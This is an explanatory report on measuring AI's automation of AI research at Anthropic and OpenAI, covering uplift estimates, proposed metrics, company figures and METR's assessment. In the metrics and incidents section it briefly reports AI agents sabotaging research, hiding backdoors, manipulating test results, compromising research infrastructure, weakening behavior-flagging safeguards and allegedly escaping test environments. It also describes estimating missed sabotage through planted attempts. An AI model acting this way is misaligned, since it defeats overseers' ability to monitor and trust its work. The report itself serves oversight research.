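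If Greenblatt came to believe in a true fourfold gain, his median forecast for AI that can take over all coding at an AI company would move from about four years away to 1.3. It would move mainly because such a large gain would mean current models are much closer to replacing engineers than he had thought, and only slightly because of faster progress.

Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that the gain was that large. His guess for Mythos, which he describes as imprecise, was about 1.55 for technical work overall and 1.75 for research engineering. In his formula, a gain of 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He also expected Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail to put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's central estimate, based on Anthropic's code output, is about 2.5, so the disagreement is not just between outside skeptics and enthusiastic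 employees.

Greenblatt also criticized one of Anthropic's reasons for not being alarmed by the faster progress that led up to Mythos. Anthropic had argued that any speedup from AI would have come from earlier models, so it would not show what Mythos could do. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up more.

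METR and Greenblatt both want better surveys, but they would ask different people. METR recommends asking managers, or specialists who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. He would like an outside organization to run the surveys at several AI companies. He expects the results to change people's AI timelines. He would shorten his own if the uplift turned out to be much larger than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it were smaller than they think.

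## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Surveys record what researchers believe about their own productivity. AI companies also have records that depend less on belief, such as logs of their agents' work, the code their staff merge and their computing bills. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from such records in 2026, most extensively in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* in September. Neither company has published all the metrics that researchers have proposed, and the missing ones would help outsiders judge how far automation has gone.

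### What a company could measure

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described 14 metrics that a company could use to track how far AI has automated its research, whether progress is speeding up as a result, and whether people can still oversee the work. The metrics fall into four types according to how the company would collect them.

| Type | What the company would collect | What it could learn |
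|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on research tasks for AI, people and mixed teams; tests for AI misbehavior and of the systems that should catch it; gains in compute efficiency | What AI can do, how closely people need to watch it and how fast methods improve |
| Survey | Staff views on productivity; AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | How useful and influential AI is in practice |
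| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | How daily work is changing and whether people catch problems |
| Organizational | Number of researchers; uses of compute; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | How the company has reorganized around AI |

Scores on research tasks are leading indicators, but many of the other metrics lag. AI might do nearly all of a company's research while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that task could be the most important step and speed up progress enormously, but barely change the metrics.

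A company would measure how its researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies what is on their screens. Chan and colleagues would count it as strong evidence of automation if researchers spent less time writing code and running experiments and more time directing AI and reviewing its output. The hours spent on review would also show how much oversight takes place. But METR's 2025 trial found the same shift in time use among programmers whom AI slowed down, so it can occur without any labor uplift. The software would also miss the thinking researchers do away from their desks, and employees might object to constant monitoring.

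The capital share is simpler to calculate:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100%

If AI takes over work from people, a company should spend more on compute relative to salaries. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If AI agents then replace $1 billion of staff costs with $0.5 billion of compute, the share rises to 87%. But if the developer instead automates nothing and doubles its compute budget to train larger models, the share rises to 86%. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. Automation should increase the inference compute used by the company's own agents, whereas larger models mostly require more training compute.

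The third metric counts incidents in which AI tries to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. For each incident, the company would record what the AI attempted, how it was detected, how serious it was, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A falling count could mean that AI is misbehaving less or that it is hiding its misbehavior better.

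A company could estimate how many sabotage attempts its monitoring misses by instructing an AI to attempt sabotage in a copy of its research systems and measuring how often the monitoring catches it. If monitoring caught 40% of these planted attempts and 10 real ones, the total number of real attempts might be about 25. That estimate assumes real attempts are no harder to catch than planted ones.

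OpenAI has already disclosed incidents of this kind. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents escaped testing environments. A regulator and a company may count incidents very differently, so the number of incidents is of little use as a metric without an agreed definition of an incident.

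### Indicators from the CSET workshop

Toner and colleagues, whose workshop took place at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had published their own list of indicators in January. Much of it resembles the later list, but some indicators differ.

One indicator of AI R&D automation is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. A company that depends on AI for its research has a reason to keep its best model internal for longer. The gap could also widen because safety testing takes longer or because the company lacks the chips to serve a large model to customers, so the gap is informative only if the company explains it.

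Another indicator compares how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and how much goes to experiments that people designed. Compute is scarce and bad experiments waste it, so this would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's judgment. Toner and colleagues also suggest estimating the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, and tracking whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that AI cannot do. If researchers do, people may still have a role in AI research even as their old tasks disappear.

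Toner and colleagues propose arranging benchmarks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Full automation requires AI to reach the top, but there may be little evidence that it will until shortly before it does. They therefore suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one lower rung to the next.

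### OpenAI's record of its agents' work

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" within a year, and in its September report it said it had succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need, so outsiders cannot really check whether OpenAI met the goal. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would advance AI research and work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), still under human supervision.

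The report's figures on task success are easier to interpret. OpenAI took them from real tasks that researchers gave its coding agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

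The September charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If a third of the outcomes were uncertain, a 50% success rate among the rest would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 33% to 67%.

OpenAI updated its method for a November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. As EconoTimes reported, the new figures count only tasks that agents completed without human help:

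| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizon. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, applied at the logarithmic midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about two hours for both October figures. On METR's newest tasks, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Some of this gap probably comes from OpenAI's stricter conditions, because real requests can be vague or impossible and a task that needs even one correction doesn't count as a success. The same calculation puts the March horizon between 14 and 23 minutes, so the horizon would have grown roughly six- to eightfold in seven months. METR's current doubling time implies about fourfold growth over the same period. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are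 much less reliable in real research than on well-defined tasks, but are improving at least as fast.

OpenAI cautions that this growth may partly reflect changes in what researchers ask agents to do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI's September report found that monitoring had become a notably larger part of what agents do. If it also became a larger part of the tasks in each time range, average success would have risen even if agents had not improved at anything. But the same report found that researchers were delegating more ambitious work over time, which would have hidden some of the improvement. Testing every new model on the same sample of past requests would separate these effects.

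OpenAI's other measures mostly show how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Running time counts the same whether an agent finds a good method or spends the day on a dead end.

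Spending figures have the same weakness. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Part of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. Text output grew even more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. It is unlikely that either group's useful output grew nearly that much.

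The number of experiments per active experimenter, a closer measure of research output, reached a record in August. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

A drop in requests for technical help at OpenAI may be better evidence than more impressive-looking statistics. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours where it solved other people's problems. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel with human helpers. This suggests that agents have removed a source of delay, though the decline doesn't show how much faster research became.

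### Anthropic's code and tasks

Anthropic's best-known internal figure is an eightfold increase in code merged per person. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked independently for longer. The timing makes AI a likely cause. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

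The share of code that AI writes will soon stop showing how much AI research is automated, because it cannot rise much further even if AI takes over much more of the research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put the share at 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge records of Claude Code sessions. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate is not comparable to OpenAI's October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks, which was less than half as high. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and each company uses its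 own AI judge.

Anthropic also reports results from fixed tests, which avoid the problem of changing requests. In one, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. AI had clearly passed people at this kind of work, where the goal is fixed and a computer can measure success.

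Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the result does not mean that Mythos has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful because they all faced the same moments. This is one of the few attempts to measure progress on the upper rungs of Toner and colleagues' ladder.

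In another project, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

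Anthropic's graph of tasks by level of automation covers more of its research than these tests do. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The share of such tasks reached 26% within six months, but sorting tasks into levels can make gradual change look sudden. If Claude's part in a typical task grew steadily, almost no tasks would count as led by Claude for a long time, and then many would start to within a few months.

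AI's share of work can also rise because AI does new work. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post objected that the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. For example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one type of error in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on these fixes, so counting them in a company's total raises AI's share even though AI hasn't taken over anything that people used to do.

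### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

Kwa's calculation of a 2.8-fold labor uplift at Anthropic starts from the eightfold increase in code and treats research as a combination of coding and everything else:

research output ∝ (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The exponents are the shares of time that researchers spent on each kind of work before AI. In this model, researchers still divide their time the same way after coding becomes faster, so the amount of other work does not change. Even if useful code really increased only slightly more than fourfold, the uplift would still be above two.

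The conclusion is more sensitive to the share of time that went into coding, as some alternative assumptions show:

| Assumption | Labor uplift |
|---|---|
| Coding took half of researchers' time, and all code is equally useful | 2.8 |
| Coding took only a third of their time | 2.0 |
| Coding took half, but useful code grew only fourfold | 2.0 |
| Coding took a third, and useful code grew only fourfold | 1.6 |
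| Coding took half, and AI also makes other work 30% faster | 3.2 |

Useful code probably grew less than eightfold. Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. It also reports that many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human-written code. But well-written code can still be unnecessary, which is why Redwood Research expected productivity to rise much less than the amount of code.

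Kwa's formula may also overstate how useful additional code is when the other work does not keep up, since somebody has to decide what to build and make sense of the results. A stricter model takes the harmonic mean of the growth in the two kinds of work. If code grows eightfold and other work does not grow at all, output rises by a factor of

2 ÷ (1/8 + 1/1) ≈ 1.8.

But researchers in that situation would do better to spend less time coding. If they divided their time optimally and still produced eight times the code, they would spend about 17% of it on coding and do about 1.7 times as much other work. The uplift would then be about 2.7, close to Kwa's figure. The stricter model gives an uplift of 1.8 or 2.7, depending on how researchers now spend their time. The time-tracking that Chan and colleagues propose would measure this.

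A survey question in OpenAI's November report allows a rough comparison. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, the uplift from agents is about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula for labor and compute, the compute answer implies an uplift of only about 1.3. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and they imply different uplifts. They also concern only the best agents, so the gain over having no AI could be larger. An uplift above two is plausible for Anthropic, but the code figure alone does not establish it.

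### Incentives and definitions

OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so when they report evidence that these agents speed up research, they are also advertising their products. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Chan and colleagues say companies might instead understate automation because they fear government intervention.

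A company that argues for regulation has a reason beyond advertising to emphasize how fast AI is advancing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its September figures alongside an essay in which its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Both companies also published less flattering details, such as the 25% success rate and the need for human intervention, which makes their figures somewhat more credible. But outsiders still cannot see what the companies measured but did not publish.

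Comparing companies is difficult because they define their measures differently, and even a single company may be inconsistent. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic measures its eightfold increase in output against 2021–2025 in one place and against 2024 in another. These baselines are not equivalent, because output was already rising in 2025.

A common standard may be emerging. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of the tasks that make up AI R&D, and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale for how automated each task is. Outsiders could compare the two companies task by task if both used the list and the scale and agreed on what to count. OpenAI measures each category by the number of tokens that agents produce, and by that measure high-level planning is still a minimal part of the agents' work. But choosing a research direction takes far fewer tokens than writing a program, so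 a token count might not show a large change in who makes the decisions.

### Metrics without limits

The published figures would be more useful for safety if companies had said in advance what they would do when the figures reached certain levels. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed such thresholds. Both companies have safety policies that mention automated research. OpenAI's policy sets a "High" threshold at the point where AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024, but it does not tie this threshold to any level of task success, agent use or code output. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop work that would pose an unacceptable risk, but does not give a number for that either.

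Bodkin and colleagues think it would be hard to set a threshold for these metrics, because no particular value marks the point at which automation becomes too risky. They propose comprehension audits to test whether people still understand the work. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain it adequately, development of that piece would stop until somebody could. They acknowledge that the idea has no real-world track record. None of the published metrics measures understanding. The closest is how often people intervene, but a researcher may correct an agent because a result looks wrong, without having read any of its code.

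OpenAI did restrict its research in the summer of 2026, but for other reasons. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models, so total use hardly changed.

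## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does, not whether that work is making their models improve faster. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of whether this was happening at Anthropic, together with a review of what Anthropic had written on the subject in August.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how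 much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

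Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Publishing the redacted evidence might not have resolved the uncertainty, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

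### The change in the trend

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of forum comments, the newer trend line on METR's graph rises about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one rose about 15.

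The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models belong in the analysis or about the scale itself. If a model goes from solving 60% of a set of hard tasks to solving 80%, it has clearly improved, but how many points it gains depends on an assumption about how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. When METR changed that assumption, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. From the published graph alone, a reader could not rule out that Anthropic had hardly accelerated.

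The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure may be misleading.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team used the redacted evidence as well as the index. Its conclusion deserves some weight because the evaluators do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt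 had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Much of the evidence concerns tasks whose results a computer can check. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. A company could double its pace on programming and mathematics while improving much more slowly at the kind of judgment METR has only begun to test.

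### A steeper line or a single jump

A steep rise over one year can come from a lasting change of pace or from one unusually large step. Suppose two developers start with the same score. One gains 29 points a year, while the other jumps 14 points at once and keeps gaining its usual 15 points a year. Their scores are equal after one year, but the first developer is 14 points ahead after two. A forecaster who mistook the jump for a lasting change of pace would overestimate the second developer's score by 14 points in the second year, and by another 14 each year after that.

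The scores of Anthropic's public models could reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at those models could argue for a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview. METR's graph adds models that Anthropic had not released, each dated from the day it became available to most employees. Their scores kept rising steeply after Mythos Preview, which makes a lasting change more plausible. They also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

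Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines, and a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from a new model raised the factor to 1.69. dprkay tentatively thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The graph has few models and large error bars, so these fits do not replace METR's estimate. Still, a forecaster could accept METR's data and expect noticeably slower progress in 2027 than the steepest line implies.

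### Explanations other than AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its evaluators had Anthropic's internal training compute figures, which outsiders lack, so they could check whether growth had sped up.

Public figures point the same way. Suppose that growth in training compute and better methods each supplied half of the old progress. If methods kept improving at the old rate, the growth rate of compute would have to triple on a logarithmic scale for overall progress to double. Frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year, so Anthropic would have needed growth of

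5 × 5 × 5 = 125-fold a year,

while its total spending on compute was growing only about fourfold. Training compute could still account for part of a jump at Mythos, if that model was unusually large for its time. It could hardly account for a whole year at double speed.

Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. But the number of researchers would have had to grow enormously to explain the acceleration. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If Anthropic had doubled its research staff in a year instead of growing at that rate, it would have ended the year with 25% more labor. If labor and experiments matter equally, methods would then improve about 12% faster, and overall progress only about 6% faster. A few exceptional people might speed up progress more than this estimate implies.

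The blogger Nostalgebraist offers a more serious alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. Nostalgebraist argues that the industry-wide speedup of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, a change visible in the public index. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. The second speedup may simply reflect large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

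If Anthropic was partly catching up, its old trend was a poor guide to how fast a company could improve without help from AI. That would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers.

METR accepts part of this argument. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

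METR believes that a new training method caused most of the initial speedup and that AI causes most of it now. Scores have risen along a fairly straight line since late 2025, so both claims can be true only if the boost from the new method faded at about the time AI's help grew. That could have happened, since reinforcement learning cannot take up a growing share of compute forever. But the trend alone cannot show whether it did, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause.

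Data from other companies could help test whether coding agents caused the acceleration. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so OpenAI's models should show a second acceleration if agents are the cause. But its agents' running hours first exceeded its researchers' working hours in the summer of 2026, so it may be too early to see one.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Under Cotra's assumption that training compute and methods each supplied half of the old progress, overall progress doubles at unchanged compute growth when

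½ + ½ × m = 2,

where m is the factor by which methods improve faster than before. This gives m = 3. If labor and experiments matter equally and R&D compute stays on its old path, then

labor^0.5 = 3, so labor = 3² = 9.

The conversion magnifies any error in the first number. The table shows the conversion for several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration. The last column uses Greenblatt's assumptions that methods supplied two-thirds of progress and that labor has an exponent of 0.55.

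| Overall progress | Methods, by Cotra's assumptions | Labor uplift, by Cotra's assumptions | Labor uplift, by Greenblatt's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 2.4× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | 4.7× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 5.3× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 12× |

The range METR would not find surprising, 1.3 to 3, thus corresponds to about 2 to 25 for labor. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, Cotra's assumptions give 6.8 instead of 9. Her range of 4 to 9 allows for this kind of uncertainty.

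She settles on about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for this. At the new pace, the difficulty rises faster but the number of people grows about as slowly as before, so AI has to help more and more to maintain that pace.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. It ignores compute and assumes that each tripling of efficiency makes further progress take twice as much labor. In the past, efficiency tripled each year and hiring doubled the labor, which was just enough to keep progress steady. If methods now improve 2.5 times as fast, labor has to grow by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, each year to sustain that pace. Hiring still doubles labor each year, so the uplift from AI has to grow about 2.8-fold a year. An uplift that started at 2.5², or about 6, would have to exceed 10 after six months.

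In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to indicate how much faster the most capable internal model made their own work. They reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra found striking. In March, the median answer in Anthropic's poll of 130 people had been about 4. Under Cotra's assumptions, and ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 makes it 2.2 times as fast. dprkay's guess about how the pace changed during 2026 is similar.

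The agreement between 10 and 12 is still weak support for either number. METR called the polls very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. Employees may also have been thinking of tasks they would never have done without AI. Kwa used Anthropic's code output in the second quarter to estimate a labor uplift of about 2.8. By the same conversion, that would make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

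In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Staff also described early signs of AI working more independently on some parts of model training. But running more experiments takes more compute, and Cotra's conversion assumes that R&D compute grew no faster than before.

### Who gets credit for the extra experiments

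Tadepalli thinks this assumption is wrong. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more good ideas to test, so each additional experiment becomes more valuable and the company should buy more R&D compute.

In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more unit of R&D compute is proportional to

(labor ÷ R&D compute)^0.55.

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, this benefit rises. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should then keep buying until the ratio returns to its old value, which takes K times as much R&D compute. With K = 3, methods improve

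3^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 1.83 × 1.64 = 3 times as fast.

Labor supplies 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute supplies 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80% figure. The result is that AI directly accounts for 44% of the acceleration and R&D compute for 36%, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The other 20% remains unexplained.

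METR's confidence about training compute does not contradict this, since training runs and experiments use compute separately. Barlark reports that METR's only other statement on the subject is that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can obtain more compute for experiments. One researcher METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. Extra compute would be most valuable in that situation.

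His argument would greatly reduce the labor uplift that Anthropic needs for Cotra's doubling, which requires methods to improve three times as fast. If R&D compute rose threefold above its old path along with labor, an uplift of 3 would be enough, instead of 9. An uplift of 3 is close to Kwa's 2.8, so extra compute could reconcile METR's estimate with the modest gain that Kwa inferred from code. The staff polls would then be four times too high.

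Tom Davidson assumes the opposite, that only labor growth has accelerated. On that assumption, R&D compute keeps growing at its earlier rate, AI accounts for nearly all of the faster progress in methods, and the uplift must be as large as Cotra's calculation implies.

The dispute is partly about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then the compute is also an effect of AI, and METR's 80% could be right. In the example above, removing both the AI and the compute it justified would return methods to their old pace. But capping R&D compute at its old path while leaving researchers their AI would still reduce the speedup in methods from 3 to 1.83. Tadepalli cares about the second case because he wants to know what regulation could achieve, and he concludes that his result supports restricting R&D compute.

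The size of the effect depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute, and his argument is weaker on this point. He acknowledges that a constant price is probably unrealistic, because a company has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. If the price of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute, the formula would attribute to AI about 80% of the combined contribution of labor and compute. He doubts the price rises that steeply. He also thinks AI's share would stay below 75% even if the price rose fourfold per doubling, provided labor and compute depend on each other more strongly than the formula assumes.

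Tadepalli would also be shocked if leading companies were slow to reallocate their chips. For slow reallocation to explain AI getting 80% of the combined credit, Anthropic would have to have completed less than a third of the optimal reallocation after a full year. A much larger exponent for labor, around 0.9, would also support METR's figure. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests that labor does not contribute nine times as much as compute.

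Anthropic may have been unable to make the full adjustment. Its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, with no obvious break in the trend. If experiments used a third of its compute before the acceleration, raising R&D compute threefold above its old path would have left no chips for training runs or customers. Anthropic could have made the full adjustment only if experiments started with a much smaller share or total compute grew much faster than usual. A partial adjustment seems likely, which would put AI's direct share between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

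Anthropic could largely resolve this by publishing its R&D compute for each month since early 2024, separately from final training runs and inference. If R&D compute rose well above its previous trend after October 2025, Tadepalli is right that it caused much of the acceleration, but if it stayed on trend, Davidson's premise holds. The timing would also matter, because an increase that came before AI helped researchers much would be an independent cause rather than a response to AI.

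Anthropic has released a snapshot of how it allocates compute, but this cannot show whether experiments have grown faster than before. The company also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work at Anthropic and monitor such metrics, which could produce the data over time needed to show this. Data on the number of researchers and on how long experiments wait for chips would help separate the effects of labor from those of compute.

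### Anthropic's threshold

The size and cause of the acceleration also matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it describes how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Cotra summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" by two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
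- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A threshold of this kind covers the danger of substantial acceleration before AI can automate research completely. In its May review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked this possibility.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its research had sped up considerably because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not have tested Anthropic's claim on its best model.

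METR could read the private version of the report, which was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

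The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was a defensible description of its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, and a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn. In the same week that METR published its review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently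 meet" the threshold.

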